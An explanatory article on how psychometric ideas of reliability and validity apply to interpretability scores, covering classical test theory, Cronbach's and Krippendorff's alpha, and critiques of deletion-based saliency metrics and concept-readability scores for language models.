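# Reliability and validity of interpretability measures

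## Interpretability scores, reliability and validity

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the program performs well on examples. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that designers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Explanations therefore have to come from people who study the network after training.

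An interpretability score is a numerical grade for an explanation of what a neural network computes, or for a method that produces such explanations. Researchers use scores because explanations take many forms and a single method can produce thousands of them. They also use scores to choose between methods and to report progress, so it matters a good deal whether the scores measure what people think they measure.

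Psychometrics, the theory of mental testing, developed around a similar problem. Psychologists cannot observe reading ability or anxiety directly and have to infer them from answers to questions. In psychometrics, reliability means consistency, defined as the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from stable differences between the objects of measurement. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, applied these concepts to the metrics that grade machine-written text, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, applied them to interpretability scores. The concepts need few changes for this use, in which features, circuits or explanation methods take the place of the pupils who sit a test.

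### What researchers score

A saliency map assigns each part of an input a number for its influence on the output. For an image classifier that labels a photograph "dog", one simple method computes how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the "dog" output, and displays the results as a heat map. A researcher can then blank out the tenth of the photograph's pixels that are brightest on the map and use the resulting fall in the "dog" output as a score for the map. Saliency maps locate the influential parts of one input but do not identify the pattern that the network responds to there, which Li and colleagues give as a reason for studying concepts instead.

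A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, which are the numbers the network's units output while it processes an input. For example, a researcher might run a language model over ten thousand words in context, record the activations at one layer, and train the classifier to tell nouns from verbs. The probe's score is its accuracy on new words. Barez and colleagues say this work peaked in 2016–2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations. However, a probe's accuracy shows only that the information is present, and later layers may not use it.

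A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature. In the simplest version, the strength of a feature on a word is ReLU(v·h + b), where h is the list of activations, v holds the feature's weights, b is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Li and colleagues give the example of a feature that is most active on words such as "Internet", "computer" and "networks". A person or a language model might describe it as "terminology related to computer networks". To grade the description, a language model receives only the description and some text, and guesses how active the feature is on each word. The autointerpretability score measures how well these guesses match the feature's real activations.

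A circuit is a set of network components and connections that a researcher proposes as the mechanism behind one behaviour. In a much-studied case, a competent language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The proposed circuit consists of attention heads, which are components that move information between word positions. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, and others copy the remaining name to the end. Researchers usually score such a proposal by neutralising everything outside the circuit, for instance by fixing those components at their average activations, and measuring how much of the preference for "Mary" remains.

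### Working without an answer key

Someone who grades a saliency map has no equivalent of a spelling test's answer key, because nobody wrote the program that the network runs. Researchers can inspect every weight, which gives them more access than a psychologist has to a pupil, but the weights carry no labels that identify one direction as "computer networks" and another as "sarcasm". Researchers can get around this by building artificial cases in which they plant the right answer, but they usually cannot do so for an ordinary trained model.

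Li and colleagues distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's computation, from its readability, which is how easily a person can understand it. People are the natural judges of readability, but they have no special authority on faithfulness. For example, a person may approve of a heat map centred on a dog's face because a human would look at the face, but the network may have relied on the grass.

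So researchers fall back on evidence that they can collect without a key. Most of it belongs to one of three families.

*Self-consistency* is agreement between results when someone repeats a measurement or method under conditions meant to be equivalent. One check is to train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points and count the features they share. *Stress robustness* is how little an explanation or score changes under deliberate perturbation of inputs, data or settings. For example, a researcher could add faint noise to the dog photograph and see whether the heat map moves. *Downstream performance* is how well an explanation method helps with a separate task, such as classification, predicting what a model will do, or steering it, which means altering its activations to change its output.

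A wrong explanation can do well on any of these measures. A "saliency method" that ignores the network and always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly self-consistent and robust. It might even help someone crop photographs whose subject is usually in the middle. High robustness, unlike high accuracy, is also ambiguous. If the added noise changes what the network computes, an explanation that stays the same is unfaithful. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) made the parallel point about people that whether stable scores support or undermine an interpretation depends on the theory of the thing being tested. For example, a test that gives the same reading every day for a year is probably not measuring mood.

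Claims of consistency can also conflate the consistency of the model, the explanation method and the score. A model is consistent if it gives the same output, through the same internal computation, for two paraphrases of a question. An explanation method is consistent if two runs on one model return the same features or the same circuit. A score is consistent if grading one fixed explanation twice gives the same number. The score can be consistent even when the method is not. For example, two SAE runs on one model might yield dictionaries that barely overlap, while a grading program gives each dictionary 0.71 every time it runs.

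Getting the same score each time the same output is graded can mean little if the scoring method is deterministic. Xiao and colleagues note that a fixed word-overlap formula such as ROUGE-1, which compares a summary with a reference text, should show perfect stability when it grades the same output twice. The formula guarantees this result, so an informative test has to vary something that matters, such as the sample of texts, the random start of the method or the language model that does the grading.

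### Classical test theory

The standard account of score consistency is classical test theory. Its ingredients, as Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, lists them, were the recognition that measurements contain errors, the treatment of error as a random variable, and the correlation coefficient. In 1904 Charles Spearman showed how measurement error weakens correlations and how to correct for it. The model itself is one line:

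X = T + E

X is the observed score of an object, T its true score and E the error. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define the true score as the expected value of the observed score over replications of the measurement, that is, the average that X would approach if the measurement went on repeating for ever. Error is whatever separates a single observation from that average. Errors therefore average to zero for each object and have no correlation with true scores, so the variances add up:

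var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Nobody can observe T, but two replications are enough to estimate the ratio. The scores from the two runs are T + E₁ and T + E₂. If the errors are unrelated, the runs share only T, so the covariance between their scores equals var(T). If the errors also have equal variance, dividing this covariance by var(X) gives the correlation between the runs. The plain correlation between two runs therefore estimates reliability.

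For example, a language model might grade the descriptions of 200 SAE features twice. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the two runs correlate at 0.80, stable differences between features account for 80% of the variance. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of E, is the standard deviation times √(1 − reliability), here about 0.045. The typical error for a difference between two features is larger, about 0.063. A researcher who ranks a feature scoring 0.57 above one scoring 0.52 is relying on a difference smaller than this error.

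A score's reliability depends on the population being scored. In the example, var(T) is 0.008 and var(E) is 0.002, so the reliability is 0.80. If the researcher keeps only the better features and var(T) falls to 0.002, the reliability drops to 0.50, even though the grading process is no noisier than before. Lee and Harris describe reliability coefficients as sensitive to the group of test takers, and the standard error as relatively insensitive to it.

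Reliability also depends on how "replication" is defined. Giving pupils the same test form twice, two parallel forms on one day, or different forms on different days yields three different coefficients. Lee and Harris warn against treating these as interchangeable, since each design lets in different sources of error, and they hold that no definition of replication is universally right. The choice depends on how far the investigator wants to generalise. For the 200 features, rerunning the same grader on the same texts might give a coefficient of 0.95, while switching to fresh texts might give 0.60, and both could be correct. An extension called generalizability theory splits E into separate sources of error like these.

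#### Averaging repeats

Averaging several replications leaves true scores alone and shrinks the error. With n repeats the error variance falls to var(E)/n, and a little algebra gives the Spearman–Brown formula, where R is the reliability of a single measurement:

reliability of the average = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a score with a reliability of 0.50 reaches 0.67 when averaged over two repeats, 0.80 over four and 0.90 over nine. The formula assumes that the repeats have unrelated errors. If a language model consistently overrates long descriptions, averaging ten of its gradings will not remove that bias.

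#### Cronbach's alpha

Often there is only one run, though it has many parts, such as the separate texts on which a grader tests a description. Cronbach's alpha estimates reliability from the agreement between parts. If Y₁ to Y_J are the scores on J parts and X is their sum, then

alpha = J/(J − 1) × [1 − Σ var(Yⱼ) / var(X)]

The bracket compares the variance of the total score with the sum of the variances of the scores on each text. If the scores on different texts are uncorrelated, the two are equal and alpha is zero. If features that score high on one text also tend to score high on others, the variance of the total exceeds the sum and alpha rises. With five texts of equal variance and an average correlation of 0.30 between them, alpha is 0.68. With twenty such texts it is 0.90, even though the average correlation is the same.

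Researchers misread alpha in two ways. First, they treat it as a sign that the parts measure a single thing, but Lee and Harris point out that nothing in its derivation requires that. Suppose ten of the twenty texts measure one property, the other ten measure an unrelated property, and texts within each group correlate at 0.60. Alpha is then 0.89. The second misreading concerns the claim, repeated by Xiao and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that alpha is a lower bound on reliability. The proof holds for errors that alpha can detect, but not for errors that stay constant within a run. Someone who computes alpha from one grader's output will therefore probably overestimate reliability across graders.

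#### The ceiling on correlations

Unreliability also limits how strongly a score can correlate with anything else. Random errors in two measures do not covary, so they add nothing to the covariance between the measures while they inflate both variances. The result, for two scores X and Y, is

observed correlation = correlation of true scores × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Since the correlation of true scores cannot exceed 1, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities is a ceiling on the observed correlation. If an automatic readability score has a reliability of 0.60 and human ratings have 0.50, the two cannot be expected to correlate above 0.55 even if their true scores agree completely. A larger sample does not raise the ceiling, a caution found in an old textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*.

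Spearman's correction for attenuation reverses the formula, so an observed correlation of 0.45 in this example becomes 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker relays cautions that the correction does not improve the measures or their predictive power, does not suit significance tests, and cannot replace precise measurement. It can help show whether a low correlation reflects noise or a real lack of relation. The corrected estimate can exceed 1 when the reliabilities used are too low.

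### When the stable part is the wrong part

Despite its name, a true score (T) is an average of observed scores, and it need not equal the real amount of the property being measured. If a grader favours long descriptions every time it runs, that bias is part of the average. Lee and Harris note that bias can therefore reduce validity without affecting reliability, and that when variance from bias does enter a reliability coefficient, it counts as true-score variance and raises the coefficient.

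An example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose people read a score as a measure of faithfulness, but faithfulness accounts for only 10% of its variance across explanations. Another 80% comes from a stable, irrelevant property, such as the frequency of the words that activate a feature, and the remaining 10% is random noise. The three components are uncorrelated with one another.

The reliability is (10 + 80)/100 = 0.90, a figure that most test publishers would be happy to print. The correlation between the score and faithfulness is √(10/100), or 0.32. Repetition hardly helps, because it removes only the noise:

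| Repeats averaged | Reliability | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Endless | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A noisier score can be a far better measure of faithfulness. If half of its variance comes from faithfulness and half from noise, a single run has a reliability of only 0.50 and a correlation with faithfulness of 0.71. Averaging nine runs raises the reliability to 0.90 and the correlation to 0.95. Choosing between the two scores by single-run reliability would therefore mean picking the wrong one.

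The correction for attenuation does not remove the effect of irrelevant properties. Suppose a second score has the same 10/80/10 make-up but a different irrelevant property. Both scores are meant to measure faithfulness, so the correlation between what they are meant to measure is 1. The observed correlation is 0.10, and the correction raises it to 0.11. If instead the two scores are meant to measure unrelated things but share the irrelevant property, they correlate at 0.80, and the correction raises that to 0.89. *True scores, latent variables, and constructs* (2002), a reply to two psychologists who wanted the correction applied routinely, argues more generally that corrected correlations are not correlations between constructs.

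### Constructs, criteria and the evidence for an interpretation

Reliability data alone cannot reveal the 10/80/10 split, because the irrelevant property carries over from one run of the score to the next as fully as the relevant one does. Detecting the split requires evidence from outside the score, and much of the vocabulary for that evidence comes from Cronbach and Meehl.

A *criterion* is an independent measure of an outcome that someone wants to predict. An employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks wants to predict good work, so a correlation between scores and good work is enough to validate the test. A *construct* is an attribute that a theory postulates and that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety proneness or faithfulness. Cronbach and Meehl argued that construct validation is necessary whenever no available criterion is fully adequate to define the quality in question.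 Most interpretability scores lack such a criterion. A team that only wants to know which SAE features will steer a model well can use steering success as its criterion, but a claim that a score tracks faithfulness needs more evidence than a single correlation.

Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the difference with an imaginary test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no further interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But it does not establish that the test measures anxiety proneness, because the test might measure academic ambition instead. The test also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety interpretation. Its negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim count against ambition.

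The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* call these patterns *convergent* and *discriminant evidence*. Three American organisations have published the *Standards* jointly since 1966, and the 2014 edition has been free to read since 2021, according to the *Testing Standards* page of the National Council on Measurement in Education. Convergent evidence comes from relationships between measures of the same or similar constructs, and discriminant evidence comes from relationships between measures of different constructs. For faithfulness, convergent evidence might be agreement between a score that deletes parts of the input and a score that intervenes on internal activations. Discriminant evidence would be a weak relationship between the faithfulness score and something like the length of the explanation. Two scores that share a grader can agree for that reason alone. Psychometricians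 check for this with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, which crosses several constructs with several methods.

Such evidence can put rough numbers on a split like 10/80/10. Cronbach and Meehl consider a supposed test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of its reliable variance (0.40 squared) is irrelevant. If it correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 36%. The relevant share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. This interval is wide, but it is more informative than simply calling the test "valid". The lower bound is uncertain because the test and the puzzle might overlap in something other than creativity.

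Disagreement between measures is harder to interpret. When two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, either test may be flawed or the construct may be poorly conceived, and the correlation does not show which. The older or more intuitive measure is not automatically more trustworthy. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged temperature by touch, and came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more regular, and a theory of heat explained why it worked, so eventually nobody would have used touch to correct it. Another measure could similarly replace human ratings of explanations as the standard, but only if it builds up a comparable record.

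Internal consistency supports an interpretation if the theory of the construct calls for parts that go together. Otherwise it may do harm, as Cronbach and Meehl wrote: "High internal consistency may lower validity." For example, a developer who drops every test text on which a faithfulness score behaves differently will raise alpha, but may also remove the only texts that tested anything besides word frequency.

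In the *Standards*, validity concerns the interpretation of scores for a proposed use, so it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test". *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2003) instead calls a test valid for an attribute exactly when its scores measure that attribute. The *Standards'* usage has a practical advantage for assessing claims about interpretability, because it requires researchers to state what they take a score to show. For example, suppose a probe on one layer of a language model separates nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy on new sentences. That accuracy is a close to ideal measure of whether a simple classifier can read the distinction off that layer. It is a poor measure of whether the model uses the distinction to predict the next word, since erasing the information might leave every prediction unchanged. Similarly, an autointerpretability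 score can be good evidence that a description predicts a feature's activity on text like the test text, but very weak evidence that the feature is a unit the model computes with.

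## Psychometric tests of saliency and concept scores

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to check interpretability scores with psychometric methods, and it examined scores for saliency maps. Five years later, Li and colleagues did something similar for concepts, meaning directions in a language model's activations. Both studies used small models, and later work changes how some of their numbers should be interpreted.

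### Scoring a map by deleting pixels

The simplest way to score a saliency map is to delete the image pixels that are brightest in the map and measure how much the classifier's output falls. A network needs a value for every pixel, so "deleting" a pixel means overwriting it with another colour.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) extends this score to a series of deletions. The researcher overwrites pixels one after another, starting with those that the map rates most relevant, and records how far the output has fallen after each step:

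AOPC = [sum over k = 1 to L of (f(x) − f(xₖ))] / (L + 1)

Here f(x) is the probability that the classifier gives its chosen class for the intact image, xₖ is the image after k deletions, and L is the number of deletions. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.90 and drops to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 over three deletions. The drops from the original probability are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, so the AOPC is 1.40/4, or 0.35. Researchers also run the procedure in reverse, deleting the least relevant pixels first. If the probability then drops only to 0.88, 0.85 and 0.80, the AOPC is about 0.04. A good map should have a high AOPC in the original order and a low one in reverse.

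Another score is the correlation, across pixels, between the relevance the map assigns to a pixel and the fall in output when that pixel is overwritten. Each pixel is restored before the next is overwritten. The score's inventors called it "faithfulness", but "correlation score" is a safer name because "faithfulness" is also the name of the property itself.

Tomsett and colleagues trained one small classifier to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They then made maps for all 10,000 test images with four saliency methods. Sensitivity analysis uses the size of the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a slight change in a pixel. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. Deep Taylor decomposition passes relevance back through the network layer by layer, and SHAP divides the output among the pixels by a rule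 from game theory. As a control, they added an edge detector, which outlines shapes in the photograph without using the network. They deleted up to 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels by replacing them with the data set's average colour, then repeated the test with random colours.

### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed statistics from psychology by treating the network as the person under examination, the saliency methods as a battery of tests, and each image as a rater who administers the battery. If a score is consistent, the methods should rank in the same order from image to image.

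Krippendorff's alpha measures this kind of agreement:

alpha = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between raters and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when all raters give the same ranking, about 0 when the rankings are random, and negative when raters disagree systematically. It is a different statistic from Cronbach's alpha. When each image yields a ranking of all the methods without ties, and disagreement is the squared difference in rank, alpha is nearly equal to the average rank correlation between two images. With five methods, the squared differences between two rankings add up to 20 on average when the rankings are random, and still add up to 10.4 on average when alpha is 0.48.

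That 0.48 was the highest value in the study. The table gives the alphas for the correlation score and for AOPC after 100 deletions.

| Score | Average colour, edge detector included | Random colours, edge detector included | Average colour, edge detector excluded | Random colours, edge detector excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
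| Correlation score | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Tomsett and colleagues compared these values with a customary minimum of 0.65, and every score fell below it. Other fields use similar limits. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) treats ratings with an alpha below 0.67 as unfit for drawing conclusions. Even the 0.48 was partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low on most images, because a wider spread among the candidates raises reliability.

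However, these limits apply to single raters, which here are single images, and hardly anyone picks a saliency method from a single image. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* reports separate coefficients for a single rater and for the average of all raters, and the same distinction applies to images. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single-image agreement of 0.48 gives an average ranking with a reliability of 0.90 after only 10 images. Even the lowest value in the table, 0.04, needs about 216 images to reach 0.90, and Tomsett and colleagues had 10,000. The average rankings in their study would therefore barely change with a fresh sample of similar photographs, which fits the very narrow confidence intervals they found around the averages. Their conclusion that average scores are a poor guide to future images holds for a single future image but not for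 the average over many.

A more basic problem with the analogy is also that psychologists who assess the same patient ought to agree, whereas a saliency method draws a new map for each image, and its map of a frog might be faithful while its map of a ship is not. If the ranking of methods then differs between images, the difference is correct, and a low alpha reflects real variation in the quality of the maps.

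A researcher could separate real variation from noise by scoring the same maps again. Tomsett and colleagues considered this test-retest check irrelevant because the saliency methods and the network were deterministic, but parts of their scoring were random. They drew the replacement colours at random in half of the runs and computed the correlation score from 100 randomly chosen pixel positions. Rescoring with new draws would have shown how much of the disagreement came from this randomness. They suspected that it explained the drop from 0.48 to 0.22 when they used random colours instead of the average colour.

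In the runs with the average colour, by contrast, nothing in the AOPC calculation varies, so a rerun would return identical numbers. The disagreement between images therefore can't be rerun noise and must come from stable differences in how each map, image and replacement colour interact. Whether those differences reflect the maps' faithfulness or the side effects of adding grey dots to photographs is a question about validity.

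### When both deletion orders agree for the wrong reason

The methods ranked in nearly opposite order depending on which pixels were deleted first. When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient × input did best if deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP did best if they were replaced with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient × input did worst. Deep Taylor decomposition did best, along with the edge detector, a control that ignores the network the maps are supposed to reflect.

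Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, edge detectors rate large patches of even colour, such as sky, as least relevant. Overwriting sky with an average colour removes little information, so the output barely falls and the edge detectors score well. Second, SHAP and gradient × input assign negative relevance to pixels that count against the chosen class, so these pixels are deleted first when the order runs from least to most relevant. Deleting them should in theory raise the output, but the classifier was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output could fall much further than it could rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8, the two methods did better than random deletion, as expected.

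Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the scores with one another across images, separately for each method. These correlations are easy to misread because a low score is better when the least relevant pixels are removed first.

| Scores compared | Sign if they agree | Sensitivity | Gradient × input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation score and AOPC, most relevant first | + | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
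| Correlation score and AOPC, least relevant first | − | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first and least relevant first | − | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AOPC most relevant first, average and random colours | + | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

The negative values in the second row are a weak form of agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues present them as a sign of inconsistency. The third row is troubling because the correlation of 0.77 for SHAP means that a SHAP map that scores well in one deletion order usually scores badly in the other.

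One likely reason is that some predictions topple easily. If the classifier is barely holding on to "frog", then deleting almost any pixels will ruin the prediction, and both AOPC scores will be high whatever the map looks like. A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Let e be the average of an image's two AOPC scores and g half of their difference, so that the scores are e + g and e − g. The part they share, e, would include how easily the prediction falls, and g is the part that depends on getting the order of the pixels right. Then

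covariance of the two scores = var(e) − var(g)

A positive correlation therefore means the shared part varies more across images than the part that counts in the map's favor. If the two parts are uncorrelated, the shared part accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variance, where r is the correlation between the scores. That is about 88% for SHAP and about 55% for the edge detector.

I would expect more similar correlations across the five columns if easily toppled predictions were the whole story.

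SHAP and gradient × input, the methods with negative relevance, have the two highest values. Their maps put strongly rated pixels at both ends of the order, so both procedures begin with pixels that matter, which probably adds to the effect. Subtracting each image's score under random deletion before computing the correlations would be a direct check. Tomsett and colleagues had the data to do this, since they scored 100 random orders per image.

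Later work on text classifiers supports the idea that deletion scores depend heavily on factors other than the saliency map. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) built toy models with four on-off inputs, all switched on. One model outputs 0.7 if inputs 1 and 2 are both on, plus 0.3 if inputs 3 and 4 are both on. Deleting any single input removes a whole term, so every order of deletion scores between 0.65 and 0.925. In another model, one input from each pair is enough to keep its term. The first deletion therefore changes nothing, and every order scores between 0.325 and 0.60, so even the best explanation of this model scores lower than the worst explanation of the first.

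Real models differ in the same way. On short restaurant and shop reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest attainable score was around 0.3 for one language model and around 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is excellent for the first model but poor for the second. The researchers propose rescaling each score by the lowest and highest values attainable for that model and input. Rescaling often reordered the models, with rank correlations between old and new orders as low as 0.25. It mostly preserved the order of explanation methods within a model, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. This is to be expected, because methods that explain the same prediction share the same lowest and highest attainable scores.

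In 2019, Tomsett and colleagues deleted the most relevant pixels first and found that the scores of different saliency methods correlated at 0.47 to 0.67 across images. They considered this relatively good "inter-method reliability". But if deleting pixels lowers the model's prediction more easily for some images than for others, such correlations would appear even if none of the maps were faithful.

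### What replaces a deleted pixel

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) show in *Back to the Baseline* that the choice of replacement colour, usually called the baseline, can determine which saliency method scores best. They scored more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and the ranking by deletion score changed markedly with the baseline.

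The problem arises even in a linear model, whose output is the sum of each pixel's value times a fixed weight. Suppose pixel A has value 0.9 and weight 1, while pixel B has value 0.1 and weight 5. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 0.9, while doing the same to B lowers it by 0.5, so A matters more. If the baseline instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the expected change is half the weight, which is 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B, so B matters more. Ranking pixels by value times weight, as gradient × input does, is therefore best with a zero baseline, but with added noise the best ranking depends on the weights alone.

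Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients give the best order under noise. For noise that only raises pixel values, the sign should be reversed, because raising a pixel with a positive weight increases the output, and the deletion score improves when the output falls. This doesn't change their main point that zeroing a pixel tests what its present value contributes, while adding noise tests how sensitive the output is to it. Because these are different properties, averaging over baselines mixes them, and the average won't converge on a single true answer.

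A variant called insertion starts with an image made entirely of baseline and restores the most relevant pixels first. Its rankings changed much less with the choice of baseline. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Insertion's stability would normally count in its favour, but it may arise because the metric consistently rewards maps that make the input resemble the training data again.

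More realistic replacements can put back the information that was deleted. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If a generative model fills in the deleted background, it adds more snow, so the classifier still has the information it relied on. Among the standard baselines they tested, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. They propose generating an image for each network that leaves its penultimate layer close to zero, and they report a better compromise between removing information and keeping images realistic.

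Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to repair the score instead. In their example with three saliency methods, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a neutral image, moves from first place to last when the deletion order is reversed. Filling in the deleted pixels with a generative model instead of pieces of training photographs has the same effect. To fix this, they subtract the result of one deletion order from that of the other, which cancels whatever the two share, including much of the effect of predictions that change easily. The resulting rankings were consistent across 40 ways of overwriting pixels. Picard and colleagues then tested the combined score with 10 baselines and 12 methods, and the rankings still changed. They attribute the difference to baselines that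 remove more information, which the earlier tests lacked.

The disagreement extends well beyond AOPC. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues compared 17 saliency methods on 20 scores across several data sets and networks. For each method, they tested whether the faithfulness scores agreed on its rank more closely than random rankings would. On image data, the scores did so in 44% of cases on average, ranging from none for one method to all for another. When a researcher reports only one faithfulness score, a method's rank can therefore depend heavily on which score they chose.

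### Mosaics and a suspiciously high alpha

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) tested saliency maps without deletion. They arranged four photographs in a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class such as "tabby cat" and two from other classes. A good map for "tabby cat" should put its positive relevance on the cats and its negative relevance elsewhere. The map can then be scored like a medical test. Precision is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the target photographs. Sensitivity is the share of the relevance on the target photographs that is positive, and specificity is the share of the relevance on the other photographs that is negative.

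They reused Krippendorff's alpha with mosaics as raters, and the agreement was much higher than in 2019. On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics the alphas ran from 0.49 to 0.85 for a network called ResNet50 and from 0.52 to 0.67 for a smaller one. These are the ResNet50 values for the four methods that assign both positive and negative relevance:

| Mosaics | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
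| Cats and sports cars | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Fresz and colleagues expected the maps to score near chance on the dog mosaics, a deliberately hard case, because the two breeds look so alike. Agreement on precision fell sharply, as expected, but agreement on sensitivity and specificity was almost perfect.

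The likely explanation is that each method's mix of positive and negative relevance stays about the same across mosaics. B-cos, one of the four, assigns almost no negative relevance, so it has high sensitivity and near-zero specificity on nearly every mosaic, whether or not its map distinguishes the breeds. If the other methods also have a typical mix, all the mosaics will rank the methods in the same order. An alpha of 0.98 would then mean that the mosaics reliably measure how positive each method's relevance tends to be.

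Fresz and colleagues considered the higher alphas of sensitivity and specificity an advantage of those scores. The dog mosaics suggest caution. Precision may be more useful despite its lower alpha, because its agreement increases with the network's ability to tell the classes apart. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method can get a perfect precision score by marking a single pixel in the right photograph, which explains nothing. They also note that a low score can result from either a poor map or a poor network.

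### Scores for concepts in language models

Li and colleagues applied the same kind of testing to concepts rather than pixels. They took 200 concepts from a middle layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Half were single neurons and half were SAE features. They computed faithfulness and readability scores for each concept on ten batches of text totaling 327,680 tokens (words or pieces of words).

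Their faithfulness scores disturb a concept and measure how the model's output changes. Ablation removes the concept from the activations h. For a concept that is simply a direction v, the smallest change that does this is

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

The alternative, a gradient score, measures the effect of an extremely small push along v. The effect of either disturbance can be measured on different outcomes, such as the model's prediction error or its score for the correct next token. These combinations gave seven faithfulness scores.

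To assess readability, Li and colleagues collected the tokens that most strongly activate a concept and measured how closely related those tokens are. Two scores, UCI and UMass, are based on how often the tokens occur together in text. Two others compare the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent them, by either distance or the cosine of the angle between them. Li and colleagues also applied the embedding scores to output tokens, which are the tokens a concept makes the model more likely to produce. They included an autointerpretability score produced with GPT-4 as well.

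#### Why four scores failed

Li and colleagues required a reliability of 0.9, a conventional minimum from a psychometrics textbook. They first computed every score twice and correlated the results. The deterministic scores passed automatically, and only the autointerpretability score fell below 0.9, probably because GPT-4 samples its answers at random. They then computed Cronbach's alpha across the ten batches of text, which eliminated UCI, UMass and the gradient score based on prediction error.

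Failing this second check means that ten batches were too few. A Cronbach's alpha of 0.9 over ten batches corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.47 between batches. A score that reaches only 0.8 over ten batches would pass with about 23, and Li and colleagues recommend more data for inconsistent scores. For UCI, more text might not be enough. One SAE feature responds to "north", "south", "east" and "west", which seems about as readable as a feature can get. Of the 200 concepts, the cosine score ranked it 1st and the autointerpretability score ranked it 3rd. UCI ranked it 172nd, which is an error of validity that arises because a passage often mentions only one compass direction.

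The rejection of the autointerpretability score looks harsher. Three people rated each concept's readability from 1 to 5, separately for input and output tokens, and their ratings agreed well, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.72 and 0.81. The rejected score matched the human input ratings about as closely as the best surviving score did:

| Correlation with human input ratings | Kendall | Pearson | Spearman |
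|---|---|---|---|
| Autointerpretability score | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Cosine score, input tokens | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Noise lowers correlations, so if a noisy score and a noiseless one correlate equally with the ratings, the noisy one probably has the stronger underlying relationship with them. For example, if the autointerpretability score had a test-retest reliability of 0.80, averaging many runs would raise its Pearson correlation from 0.70 to about 0.78. The better argument for the cosine score is that it is cheaper, since the GPT-4 procedure cost about a dollar per concept.

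#### What the surviving scores measure

The input version of the cosine score had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with human ratings of input tokens but only 0.24 with ratings of output tokens. The output version showed the reverse, with correlations of 0.80 for output and 0.23 for input. Each version therefore tracks something specific to its own set of tokens and doesn't just pick out concepts that people like in general.

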